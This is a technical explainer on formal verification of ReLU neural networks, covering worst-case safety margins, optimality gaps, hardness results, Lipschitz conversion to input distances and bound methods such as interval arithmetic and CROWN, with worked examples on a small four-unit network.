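# Safety margins in neural network verification: how far the worst case lies from the decision boundary, and why the gap between its bounds must be small

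## Verification as a search for the worst case

Neural network verification mathematically proves that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set, or finds an input on which it fails. It draws on formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. Testing checks only some of the inputs, so a classifier that correctly labels ten thousand slightly altered photographs may still mislabel the next one. A proof covers every input in the set, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

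The requirement has to be precise enough to prove. Nobody can write a formula for which pictures show a dog, and Bollig notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that someone with such a formula would probably not need the network. Robustness is much easier to state, because it requires only that small changes to an image not change its label. Most verification problems are about robustness, but the same methods apply to controllers, power systems and other uses where a network's output has to stay within limits. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a pool of 3,618 verification problems, on networks with between about a hundred and 138 million parameters.

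### The network, the inputs and the specification function

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU.

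Each ReLU unit is either on, and copies its input, or off, and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The network's graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where some unit turns on or off.

The perturbation set C contains the inputs under test. Usually it is every point within radius δ of a chosen input x0, for instance every image that differs from a given photograph by at most δ in each pixel. The specification function f turns the network's output into a single number that is positive when the requirement holds. A classifier produces one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score, so against a single rival class the natural choice is

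f(x) = (score of the true class at x) − (score of the rival at x).

The worst-case value, or verification optimum, is the smallest value f takes on the set:

f* = min f(x) over all x in C.

The requirement holds on all of C exactly when f* is positive, so checking it for infinitely many inputs reduces to finding the sign of one number. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) pose the problem this way in *E-Globe*, a recent verifier.

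Requirements that set a threshold on an output take the same form. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) use a toy network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and the output y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2). The task is to prove y > −5. Subtracting the threshold gives f = y + 5, which only requires changing a bias in the last layer. Since y equals −|x1 + x2|, its minimum is −4, so f* = 1 and the requirement holds.

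### Several conditions, one number

Most requirements have more than one condition. A digit classifier must score the true digit above the nine others, so f must include all nine comparisons. Bunel and colleagues combine conditions using minima and maxima. If g1 > 0 *and* g2 > 0 must both hold, then f = min(g1, g2), which is positive only when both are. If it is enough that g1 > 0 *or* g2 > 0, then f = max(g1, g2). Nesting minima and maxima covers any combination of linear conditions on the output.

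For the ten-class problem, f is the smallest of nine score differences, and f* is the smallest value that any of them reaches anywhere in C. The order of two minimisations does not matter, so a verifier can minimise each difference over C separately and keep the lowest result. If the worst cases for an image of a 7 were 0.4 against the digit 1 and above 1.2 against every other digit, f* would be 0.4.

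When a requirement joins conditions with OR, minimising each one separately can't establish whether the requirement always holds. Suppose the two conditions are given by g1 = x + 0.1 and g2 = 0.1 − x, for x between −1 and 1. Each function falls to −0.9 somewhere in that range, so neither condition holds throughout. But the larger of the two is always 0.1 + |x|, whose minimum is 0.1, so at least one condition holds at every x and the combined requirement is met.

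The encoding also stays within ReLU networks. Bollig gives a three-unit network that computes a maximum exactly, max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), and a minimum follows from min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). A verifier can append these units to the network it is checking.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard query language. A query lists constraints on inputs and outputs, and the verifier must determine whether any input satisfies them. In the competition, the constraints describe a counterexample. Robustness is an AND over the rival classes, since the correct class must beat every one of them, so a counterexample is an OR, an input in C at which class 1, or class 2, or any other wrong class wins. The answer "unsat" means that no such input exists and the network is therefore robust on C.

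### Verdicts and the two bounds behind them

Verifiers seldom calculate f* outright. They close in on it from both sides. A lower bound l is a number that provably does not exceed f*, and it usually comes from a relaxation, a simpler problem that allows everything the network can do and more. An upper bound u is the value of f at some actual input in C. Running the network once supplies an upper bound, although finding a low one takes a search. Together they give

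l ≤ f* ≤ u,

and the width u − l is the optimality gap. A search may stop when the gap falls to a chosen tolerance ε. (Notation varies a good deal here. Bunel and colleagues use ε for the tolerance and also for the radius, which is δ above.)

The verdict follows from where the two bounds lie:

- If l > 0, every input in C meets the requirement and the verdict is safe.
- If u ≤ 0, the input that produced u is a counterexample and the verdict is unsafe.
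- If l ≤ 0 < u, the sign of f* is still open and the verdict is unknown.

Conventions differ on the case f* = 0, where the true class and a rival tie. Bunel and colleagues require a strictly positive minimum, while Li and colleagues count zero as safe. The list above uses the strict convention.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) notes that an unsafe verdict requires only a single witness, whereas a safe verdict requires an inequality over the whole set. Anyone can check a witness by running the network on it. The competition rules therefore require the tool that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample when two tools disagree. Ladner and colleagues award ten points for a correct verdict of either kind, give none for an unknown or a timeout, and deduct 150 for a wrong answer, so one wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen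 correct ones.

A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every problem as safe or unsafe, but an incomplete one may stop at unknown. The competition entry SuperSimple is incomplete. It searches for a counterexample, then computes lower bounds with one method and again with an optimised version of that method, and reports unknown if none of these steps settles the problem. An incomplete verifier can still be sound, meaning that it reports safe only when the requirement holds. SobolBox, another entry, estimates the range of the outputs from sampled and optimised inputs, so its developer describes its safe verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

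In practice, complete and incomplete verifiers differ less than the definitions suggest, because a complete verifier that runs out of time also returns no verdict. Li and colleagues class E-Globe as formally incomplete, even though it encloses f* in an interval of width at most ε. Even a very narrow interval can contain zero, which leaves the sign of f* undetermined.

### Why the exact problem is hard

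*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives what is probably the clearest account of what makes the problem hard. If we know which ReLU neurons are on and which are off at a counterexample, the network is linear for that pattern, and finding the input is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The only hard part is choosing the pattern. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout C has one possible state, but an unstable neuron, whose input can be positive or negative over C, has two, so k unstable neurons have up to 2^k combinations.

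Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A correct guess can be checked quickly, and an algorithm that solved every instance quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Katz and colleagues announced the result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in both halves of the proof and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Proving safety is the complementary task, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) establishes the matching hardness result for it, also for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

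Other simplifications have not helped much. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete for networks only four units wide, if they can be deep. The hard cases also do not depend on finely tuned weights that a little random noise would spoil, a possibility Soltanalian raised. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on every noisy network, even when the noise has a fixed standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005.

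Approximating f* is also hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The same holds for the minimum, because flipping the sign of the output turns one problem into the other. Hardness for a fixed additive tolerance such as ε follows from Soltanalian's construction, which turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network. The network's largest output is m/3 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and at most 3m/10 if every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, so computing the optimum with an error below m/60 is also NP-hard. For long enough formulas, m/60 exceeds any tolerance fixed in advance.

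These theorems concern the worst instances, and they rule out a method that is always fast and always exact. Soltanalian states explicitly that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The number of unstable neurons, which depends on δ as well as on the network, often affects difficulty more than size alone.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

With one input and four ReLU units, the worst case can be found on paper. Let

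f(x) = 0.95 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2 ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2.5 ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(x − 0.5),

with x0 = 0 and δ = 1, so that C is the interval from −1 to 1. One can read f as the score of the true class minus the score of a single rival.

The first unit is on throughout C. The other three are unstable and switch on at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Three unstable neurons allow eight on/off patterns in principle, but these units switch on in order as x grows, so only four patterns occur. The graph has four straight pieces, with slopes −1, +1, −1.5 and +1.5. A straight piece takes its lowest value at one of its ends, which leaves five points to check:

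| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

The smallest entry is 0.2, so f* = 0.2, and the worst input is x = 0.5. The function also has a shallower local minimum at x = −0.5, where f = 0.45. Every small step away from that point raises f, although f is lower elsewhere in C. The requirement holds on the whole interval, so the verdict is safe.

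The same method is laborious even for small networks. For networks with three inputs and 32 ReLU units, Soltanalian had to check 8,436 candidate corner points per network. Froese and colleagues note that a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. They also show that, under a common conjecture about the time logical search requires, listing the pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

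To prove the example network safe, a verifier only needs to show that f stays above zero, so a lower bound of 0.01 would give the same verdict as the exact minimum of 0.2. Bunel and colleagues noted in 2020 that verification does not require the exact global minimum. They added that the minimum still measures how far the property is satisfied or violated, and that a positive minimum is the margin by which the property holds. For the example network, that margin is 0.2.

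## What the safety margin measures, and what it does not

Li and colleagues define the safety margin as the distance from f* to the decision boundary, "e.g., zero". If f is positive exactly when the requirement holds, the boundary is at zero and the signed margin is f*. If f omits the threshold, the margin is measured from the threshold instead. For the toy requirement y > −5, the margin is 1 either way.

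In the definition by Li and colleagues, the decision boundary is a value on the scale of outputs, and the margin is a difference between two values of f. For a classifier, the margin is therefore in the units of the logits, the raw class scores that the last layer produces before a softmax function turns them into probabilities. *SART* (2026), which proposes a way to shrink verification problems, minimises the same difference of logits between the correct class and a competitor. In most writing on classifiers, the decision boundary is instead a surface in input space, the set of images at which two classes tie, and the distance to it is the size of the change that takes an image there. A margin of 0.2 means that the correct class leads by 0.2 at the worst input in C. It does not measure how much a pixel would have to change to overturn that lead.

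*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes tools that compute a "distance" that looks like the safety margin and split the problem into parts when it is negative. This distance is only a lower bound on f*, so it can be negative even when the margin is positive.

### Nominal margin, safety margin and input-space distance

The four-unit network has a safety margin of 0.2. Its nominal margin, the value of f at the unperturbed input x0 = 0, is 0.95. Its input-space distance, the smallest change to x0 that makes f negative, is infinite. f only rises to the right of x = 0.5, and every unit is off to the left of x = −1, where f stays at 0.95, so no input makes f negative.

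Lowering the constant in f from 0.95 to 0.65 reduces every value by 0.3, which gives a nominal margin of 0.65 and a safety margin of −0.1. The input-space distance changes from infinite to finite. To the right of x0, f falls with slope −1.5 and reaches zero at 0.65/1.5, or about 0.433. To the left, it never drops below 0.15. The nearest violation is therefore just beyond 0.433, although the worst one is at 0.5.

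### How the worst case changes with the radius

The safety margin depends on δ. For the original network, f* equals 0.95 − 1.5δ up to δ = 0.5 and stays at 0.2 after that.

| δ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f*, original network | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| f*, constant lowered by 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The curve never rises as δ grows, because a larger perturbation set contains every input in the smaller one, and adding inputs cannot raise a minimum. It stays flat where none of the added inputs has a smaller margin than the existing worst case. At δ = 0 the only input is x0, so the curve starts at the nominal margin. It crosses zero at the input-space distance, which is 0.433 for the lowered network. The original network's curve does not cross zero.

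A reported safety margin means little without its radius δ, because the margin curves of two networks can cross as δ grows, which reverses their ranking. Take f1 = 5 − 50x and f2 = 0.5 − 0.5x, both around x0 = 0. At δ = 0.05 their safety margins are 2.5 and 0.475, so f1 looks much safer. At δ = 0.2 the margins are −5 and 0.4, so f2 ranks higher. The function f1 starts higher but falls a hundred times faster, and it reaches zero at a distance of 0.1, compared with 1 for f2.

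### Converting a margin into an input distance

A bound on how steeply f can change turns a margin into a statement about inputs. The function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

Suppose f* = m is positive at radius δ, and take an input y outside the set, at distance δ + s from x0. The straight line from x0 to y leaves the set at a point x that is exactly s away from y. Since x is in the set, f(x) is at least m. Moving from x to y can lower f by at most L·s, so

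f(y) ≥ m − L·s.

The right-hand side is positive as long as s is less than m/L, so no input closer to x0 than δ + m/L can violate the requirement. If the verifier has not determined f* exactly, the same argument holds with any positive lower bound l in place of m.

The steepest slope in the example network is 1.5, so L = 1.5. For the lowered network at δ = 0.2, f* is 0.35 and the conversion gives 0.2 + 0.35/1.5 = 0.433. This is the exact distance, because f falls at its steepest slope all the way to zero. For the original network at the same radius, f* is 0.65 and the conversion gives 0.633, but the true distance is infinite. The result is valid but very pessimistic because the conversion assumes that f keeps falling at its steepest slope.

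Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, note that computing L exactly is NP-hard, but that overestimates still give valid lower bounds on the distance. An overestimate of L only makes m/L smaller. The steepest slope found at a sample of inputs is not a safe substitute because it may underestimate L, which can make m/L larger than the true distance.

L must also match the norm used to measure δ. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) uses Hölder's inequality, which implies that a linear function with weight vector a can fall by at most δ times the ℓq norm of a over a ball of radius δ in the ℓp norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. If δ limits the Euclidean length of the change, L is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If δ limits the change to each pixel separately, L is the sum of the absolute weights. For a 28-by-28-pixel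 image with a weight of 0.01 on each pixel, L is 0.28 in the first case and 7.84 in the second. A margin of 0.5 would then add 1.79 to the Euclidean radius but only 0.064 to the per-pixel radius. Using the Euclidean L for a per-pixel limit would therefore overstate the extra safe distance by a factor of 28.

The same inequality limits attacks. To change a label, an attacker must move the input far enough to erase the clean input's margin, and then farther to build a margin for the wrong class. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this limit to detect attacks. If the clean input has a large margin and the perturbation is small, a successful adversarial example must have a small margin, so a small margin is a warning sign. The clean input isn't available when the network is running, so the detector has to use a substitute,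 such as the average of nearby points.

### The scale problem

Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 10 makes every class score ten times larger. The network's decision stays the same at every input because the highest score is still the highest, but a safety margin of 0.2 becomes 2.

| | original network | last layer × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| nominal margin | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| safety margin at δ = 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
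| Lipschitz constant L | 1.5 | 15 |
| safety margin / L | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| safety margin / nominal margin | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| input-space distance | infinite | infinite |

Comparing raw margins between two classifiers is therefore unreliable, even when they have the same architecture and training data. Converting the scores to probabilities does not fix this. With two classes, the first network's lead of 0.2 gives the true class a softmax probability of 55%, and the second network's lead of 2 gives it 88%. The second network is exactly as easy to fool as the first, even though it looks more confident at its worst input.

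Dividing the margin by L removes the scale and gives a result in input units. That result depends on how accurately L is estimated, and a large overestimate can make a robust network look fragile. If L is overestimated by a factor of two for one network and fifty for another, a comparison between them mostly reflects the quality of the estimates.

Dividing by the nominal margin takes much less computation, because finding f(x0) requires only one run of the network. The quotient is the share of the original lead that remains under the worst perturbation, which is 21% in the example. It works well for tracking one input as δ grows, but it can be badly misleading for comparing different inputs. An image with a nominal margin of 0.01 and a safety margin of 0.009 keeps 90% of its lead, although it was almost on the boundary before any perturbation.

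Li and colleagues instead normalise the error of a computed bound, dividing it by |f*|. This also removes the scale, but the ratio becomes very large when f* is close to zero. For a standard gradient-based attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they report an average absolute error of 0.17 at δ = 0.01 and 0.204 at δ = 0.03. The average relative error rose from 0.32 to 5.781. Since the absolute error barely grew, some of the worst-case values at the larger radius probably lay near zero.

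The most robust remedy is to find the input-space distance, which depends on the scale of the inputs but not on that of the outputs. Pixels share a natural range, but a controller might take a speed, an angle and a position, and then someone has to decide what change in speed is equivalent to a change of one degree. That choice is still the same for every network with those inputs.

A margin is also easier to judge if we know how large a lead the network can produce. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) examined this for a network that recognises handwritten digits. The verifier found an image on which the score for "2" was at least 30 above every other score, and proved that no image gives a lead of 50, so a margin of 0.2 would be small for that network.

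A margin can be interpreted directly when the output has physical units. Li and colleagues allow f to be a constraint residual, the amount by which a quantity stays within its limit. Suppose a network predicts the power flow on a transmission line, and f is the line's limit minus the prediction. A margin of 3 megawatts means that the predicted flow stays at least 3 megawatts below the limit for every input in C. The scale isn't arbitrary, because multiplying the last layer by 10 would ruin the predictions. An engineer can compare the 3 megawatts with the network's known prediction error.

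### Negative margins, and how many inputs fail

A negative margin gives the size of the worst violation. In the lowered network, f* = −0.1 means that the rival class leads the true one by 0.1 at x = 0.5 and by no more than that anywhere in C. For the transmission line, a margin of −3 megawatts would mean a predicted overload of 3 megawatts at the worst input. The size helps an engineer decide what to do next. Slightly tightening an operating limit might fix an overload of 0.01 megawatts, but one of 50 megawatts probably requires a different network.

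The depth of a violation does not determine how much of the input set fails. The lowered network has a safety margin of −0.1 and fails between x = 0.433 and x = 0.567, about 6.7% of the interval from −1 to 1. The constant function f = −0.1 has the same margin but fails everywhere. If the sides of the network's dip around 0.5 were a thousand times steeper, the margin would still be −0.1, but only about 0.007% of the interval would fail. The margin is the same in all three cases because it is only the lowest value the function takes on the interval.

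The safety margin does not give the probability of failure, which depends on a distribution over the inputs that the definition of f* does not include. The worst input might be an image that no camera will ever take, or one that turns up every day. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats such questions as a separate verification problem. A positive margin does guarantee that no input in C fails, whatever the distribution, but it does not determine how often real inputs will fall outside C.

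### Measuring the input-space distance directly

The simplest way to find the input-space distance is to run an ordinary verifier at several radii. If the verdict is safe at one radius and unsafe at a larger one, the distance lies between them, and testing the midpoint halves the interval. Ehlers did this in 2017 for a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles. For each of 100 inputs, he searched radii between 0 and 0.05 to a precision of 0.002. That precision takes five halvings per input, so the search produced 500 verification problems.

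The search works because the verdicts are monotone in the radius, for the same reason that the curve of f* never rises. But a plain binary search solves the problem at each radius from scratch. Jordan and colleagues criticised the exact verifiers of the time for this in 2019 and proposed GeoCert, which needs no sequence of trial radii. GeoCert uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes (regions with flat faces) and is linear within each one. It starts in the polytope that contains x0, computes the distance from x0 to each of its faces and puts the faces in a queue, nearest first. Then it repeatedly takes the nearest face off the queue. If the face belongs to the decision boundary, its distance is the answer. Otherwise the algorithm crosses into the neighbouring polytope and adds that polytope's faces to the queue.

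Every face still in the queue is at least as far away as the one just removed, so that face's distance is always a proved lower bound on the margin. On the original four-unit network, this bound rises from 0.5, the distance to the nearest outer creases, to 1. Then the queue is empty and no decision boundary exists. For the lowered network, the nearest face away from x0 is the decision boundary itself, at 0.433. The method's weakness is that the number of polytopes can grow exponentially. The user can stop at any time and keep the bound reached. Jordan and colleagues reported tighter bounds than earlier methods under moderate time limits.

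Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Robustness verification of ReLU networks via quadratic programming*, gave up exactness for speed. They wrote each unit's output x, for an incoming value y, as three conditions: x ≥ 0, x ≥ y and x(x − y) = 0. The last condition forces x to equal either 0 or y, which makes the problem hard. They dropped it and instead added the product x(x − y), times a positive weight λ, to the squared distance they were minimising. Every product is zero in the true network, so the added terms don't change the objective at its closest violation. The relaxed problem also allows other points, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true squared distance. Larger weights tighten the bound, but weights that are too large make the problem non-convex and hard to solve. The search for suitable weights is done once per network, and each input then needs one quadratic program per rival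 class. Unlike most relaxations, the basic version needs no initial radius and no bounds on individual neurons.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, followed the gradient of f in a straight line from x0 until f reached zero. The length t of that line is an upper bound on the distance d, because it ends at a real point on the boundary. Their contribution was an error estimate,

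t/ρ < d ≤ t,

where ρ is between √2 and 2. With their preferred value of about 1.46, the true distance is more than 68% of t. The lower half of the estimate holds only close enough to the boundary, and it requires a smooth f, which a ReLU network does not have at its creases. The authors argue that a smooth function could stand in for the network, but the region in which the estimate is valid is hard to compute, and they estimated it by experiment. Away from the boundary the method can fail completely. Start the lowered example network at x = −0.1, where f slopes upward to the right. The gradient then sends the search left, into the shallow dip at −0.5, where f is still 0.15. It never finds the violation on the other side.

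More recently, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) has used the same basic ideas to test verifiers. It computes exact distances on small networks with a mixed-integer program, which has a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit to record whether the unit is on. For each rival class, the program finds the smallest per-pixel change that lets the rival tie with the true class, and the smallest of these changes is the distance. At any radius below that distance, the correct verdict is "safe", so a verifier that reports a counterexample there has a bug.

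*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) returns to binary search and avoids much of the repeated work. If a combination of on and off units cannot produce a violation within a large radius, it cannot produce one within a smaller radius either, so the method records the combinations that the verifier rules out and reuses them in later queries. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses algebra to project the input onto the decision boundary of networks with polynomial activation functions. It has to exclude points where the true class ties with a rival but a third class scores higher than both, because the label has already changed there.

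Attacks give upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes any misclassification. Each successful change is at least as large as the distance, and the collected results show how accuracy over a whole dataset falls as the allowed change grows. A lower bound requires a proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general text on deep learning theory, makes the same distinction when it defines certification as proving a lower bound on the radius without relying on whether any particular attack succeeds.

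The two bounds can also come from separate optimisation problems. *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible* (2025) does this for power grids, without a neural network, to find the smallest change in electricity demand that leaves the operator with no feasible way to run the generators. One model searches for such a change, or attack, which gives an upper bound, but it is hard to prove with this model that no smaller attack exists. Another searches for a control policy that can handle every change up to a given size, which gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, the smallest attack is known, even though neither model could prove it alone.

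A certified radius must not be an overestimate. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses bisection to find the largest certifiable radius for classifiers that average their predictions over random noise. The user chooses the tolerance, and the algorithm reports the lower end of the final interval. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) observes that certifying an input usually means comparing its radius with one fixed in advance, which gives only a yes-or-no answer. Its own method uses the certified output bounds directly.

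### Other meanings of "safety margin"

"Safety margin" has no fixed meaning in the literature, and the quickest way to tell what an author means by it is to check the units. Ehlers used it for the input radius that his bisection search found and, in the same paper, for a numerical tolerance of 0.0001 for comparing computed values and a zone of clearance around each simulated vehicle. The "robustness margin" in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* is also an input distance.

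Even papers that measure the output may use opposite signs. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) counts an input as robust when the worst-case margin is negative for every rival class. A reader who applied the convention of Li and colleagues to a margin of −0.2 from that paper would mistake a robust network for an unsafe one.

Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins*, define the safety margin at an input as the softmax probability of one class divided by that of another, so a tie is 1 rather than 0. They use it to compare "twins", two networks trained for the same task, such as a medical classifier and a compressed version that fits on a wearable device. The relative safety margin is one network's safety margin divided by the other's. Its logarithm is the difference between the two networks' logit margins. If that difference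 is positive for every input in the set, the first network is right whenever the second is.

The comparison must use the same input for both networks. Suppose a compressed copy of the four-unit network has a margin 0.05 lower than the original at every input. The original's margins lie between 0.2 and 0.95, and the copy's between 0.15 and 0.90. These ranges alone would allow a difference anywhere from −0.7 to 0.8, although it is always 0.05. Baninajjar and colleagues therefore minimise the difference directly, using a relaxation of both networks together. They found that compression typically made the margins worse, whereas several earlier studies had suggested that it preserved or improved robustness.

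Their measure also has the scale problem. Multiplying a network's last layer by 10 increases the margin wherever the network is correct, but doesn't change its decision on any input.

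## Lower bounds: how much safety can be proved

Five evaluations were enough to find the worst case of the four-unit network. That approach is infeasible for networks with hundreds of unstable neurons, so a verifier usually starts by proving a lower bound on f*.

The lower bound comes from a relaxation. Each run of a network produces a list of values: the input, the output of every unit and finally f. A relaxation is a set that contains every such list, along with others that no input can produce. Since it contains the worst input's list, the smallest f in the relaxation is at most f*. If that smallest f is positive, the network is safe. If it is negative, it may come from a list that no input can produce, so whether the network is safe remains unknown.

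### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. It does the opposite for the highest value. ReLU is a non-decreasing function, so applying it to both ends gives the range of the unit's output, which is then used to calculate the ranges in the next layer.

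In the example network x runs from −1 to 1, so the four ReLU outputs range over 0 to 2, 0 to 1.5, 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.5. The lowest combination is

0.95 − 2 + 2·0 − 2.5·1 + 3·0 = −3.55,

against a true minimum of 0.2. No input comes anywhere near it. The third unit outputs 1 only at x = 1, but the second outputs 0 only when x is −0.5 or less. Interval arithmetic keeps no record that both depend on the same x.

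### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation limits each unit's output according to its input. Take an unstable unit whose input y lies between a and b, with a negative and b positive. Its output z = max(y, 0) plots as two straight pieces that meet at zero. The triangle relaxation, which Ehlers used in 2017, allows every point in the triangle between that bend and the two ends:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ b(y − a)/(b − a).

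These constraints are linear, and so are the equations that connect the layers, so a linear program finds the lowest f.

In the example, the second and fourth units have positive weights, so minimising f pushes their outputs down to the lower edges of their triangles, where they match the ReLU function and add no error. The third unit causes all of the error. Its weight is −2.5, so minimising f pushes its output up to the top edge of its triangle, (x + 1)/2. The minimum is at x = 0.5, where the ReLU outputs 0.5 but the relaxation allows 0.75. The extra 0.25 lowers f by 0.625, from 0.2 to −0.425.

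### CROWN: one line per neuron

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that solving the linear program takes too much computation for large networks. CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids solving it by replacing each unstable unit with a single straight line.

CROWN works backwards from the output. If a unit's weight is negative, CROWN uses the top edge of the triangle, because overstating the unit's output can only lower f. If the weight is positive, it uses a line through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1, since such a line never rises above ReLU. The usual rule picks a slope of 1 if b is larger than −a and 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and ReLU.

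| Unit | Input range | Weight in f | Line used | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) | 0 to 2 | −1 | x + 1 (exact) | −x − 1 |
| ReLU(x + 0.5) | −0.5 to 1.5 | 2 | x + 0.5 (slope 1) | 2x + 1 |
| ReLU(x) | −1 to 1 | −2.5 | (x + 1)/2 (top edge) | −1.25x − 1.25 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | −1.5 to 0.5 | 3 | 0 (slope 0) | 0 |

Adding the last column to the constant 0.95 gives −0.25x − 0.30, a straight line that stays below f on all of C. Its minimum is −0.55, at x = 1.

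In a deeper network, CROWN repeats this at every layer. It multiplies the current coefficients by the layer's weights to get a coefficient for each unit in the previous layer, then chooses that unit's line by the coefficient's sign. The pass ends with a linear function of the input, w·x + c. If each pixel can change by at most δ, the minimum of that function is w·x0 + c − δ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients.

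CROWN needs the input range of every hidden unit before it can draw the lines, and it finds each range by running the same backward pass from that unit. CROWN-IBP takes the ranges from interval arithmetic instead, which is simpler but gives wider ranges and therefore bigger triangles.

### α-CROWN and β-CROWN

The slope rule sets each unit's slope separately, without accounting for the effect on the final bound. α-CROWN treats the slopes of the lower lines as variables and adjusts them together by gradient ascent. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

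In the example, raising the fourth unit's slope from 0 to α adds 3α(x − 0.5) to CROWN's line, which becomes

(3α − 0.25)x − 0.30 − 1.5α.

At α = 1/12 the line is flat and the bound is −0.425, the same as the linear program's. No other slopes improve on it, because the error comes from a top edge and α-CROWN tunes only the lower lines. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the triangle program as the tighter method when the units' ranges are well chosen, though it takes more computation.

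β-CROWN handles the extra constraints that appear when a verifier splits a problem by fixing some units on or off. Suppose it fixes the fourth unit on, so that only inputs with x − 0.5 ≥ 0 count. That unit is now exactly x − 0.5, and CROWN's line becomes 2.75x − 1.8. Minimising this over the whole of C gives −4.55 at x = −1, an input that the split has ruled out. The bound has become much worse because the calculation ignores the split.

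β-CROWN subtracts β(x − 0.5), where the multiplier β is zero or positive. For the inputs that count, the subtracted amount is never negative, so the line still lies below f. Setting β to 2.75 cancels the slope:

2.75x − 1.8 − 2.75(x − 0.5) = −0.425.

For a unit fixed off, the added term has the opposite sign. With one input, a verifier could restrict x to the range from 0.5 to 1. In a deep network, the inputs that turn a unit on rarely form a simple range of pixel values, so β-CROWN adds the multiplier at that unit during the backward pass and tunes it along with the slopes. This split does not improve on −0.425, because the third unit is still relaxed.

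### Errors on a trained network

Li and colleagues measured f* − l for ten MNIST images of handwritten digits, on a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They took f* from an exact solver. Relative errors are again fractions of |f*|.

| Method | Error, δ = 0.01 | Relative error, δ = 0.01 | Error, δ = 0.1 | Relative error, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 2.57 | 0.38 | 68.01 | 9.69 |
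| CROWN | 0.47 | 0.07 | 42.73 | 5.75 |
| α-CROWN | 0.47 | 0.07 | 35.53 | 5.02 |

At the small radius (δ = 0.01), CROWN's bound is typically within 7% of the true value, which is good enough for most purposes. At the larger radius (δ = 0.1), all three bounds are close to useless as estimates of the margin. Tuning the slopes reduces CROWN's error by about 17% at δ = 0.1 but by only 1% at δ = 0.01. Tuning takes at least 50 times as long as running CROWN without it, but at about a tenth of a second per image, it is still much faster than the exact solver, which averaged 161 seconds at δ = 0.1.

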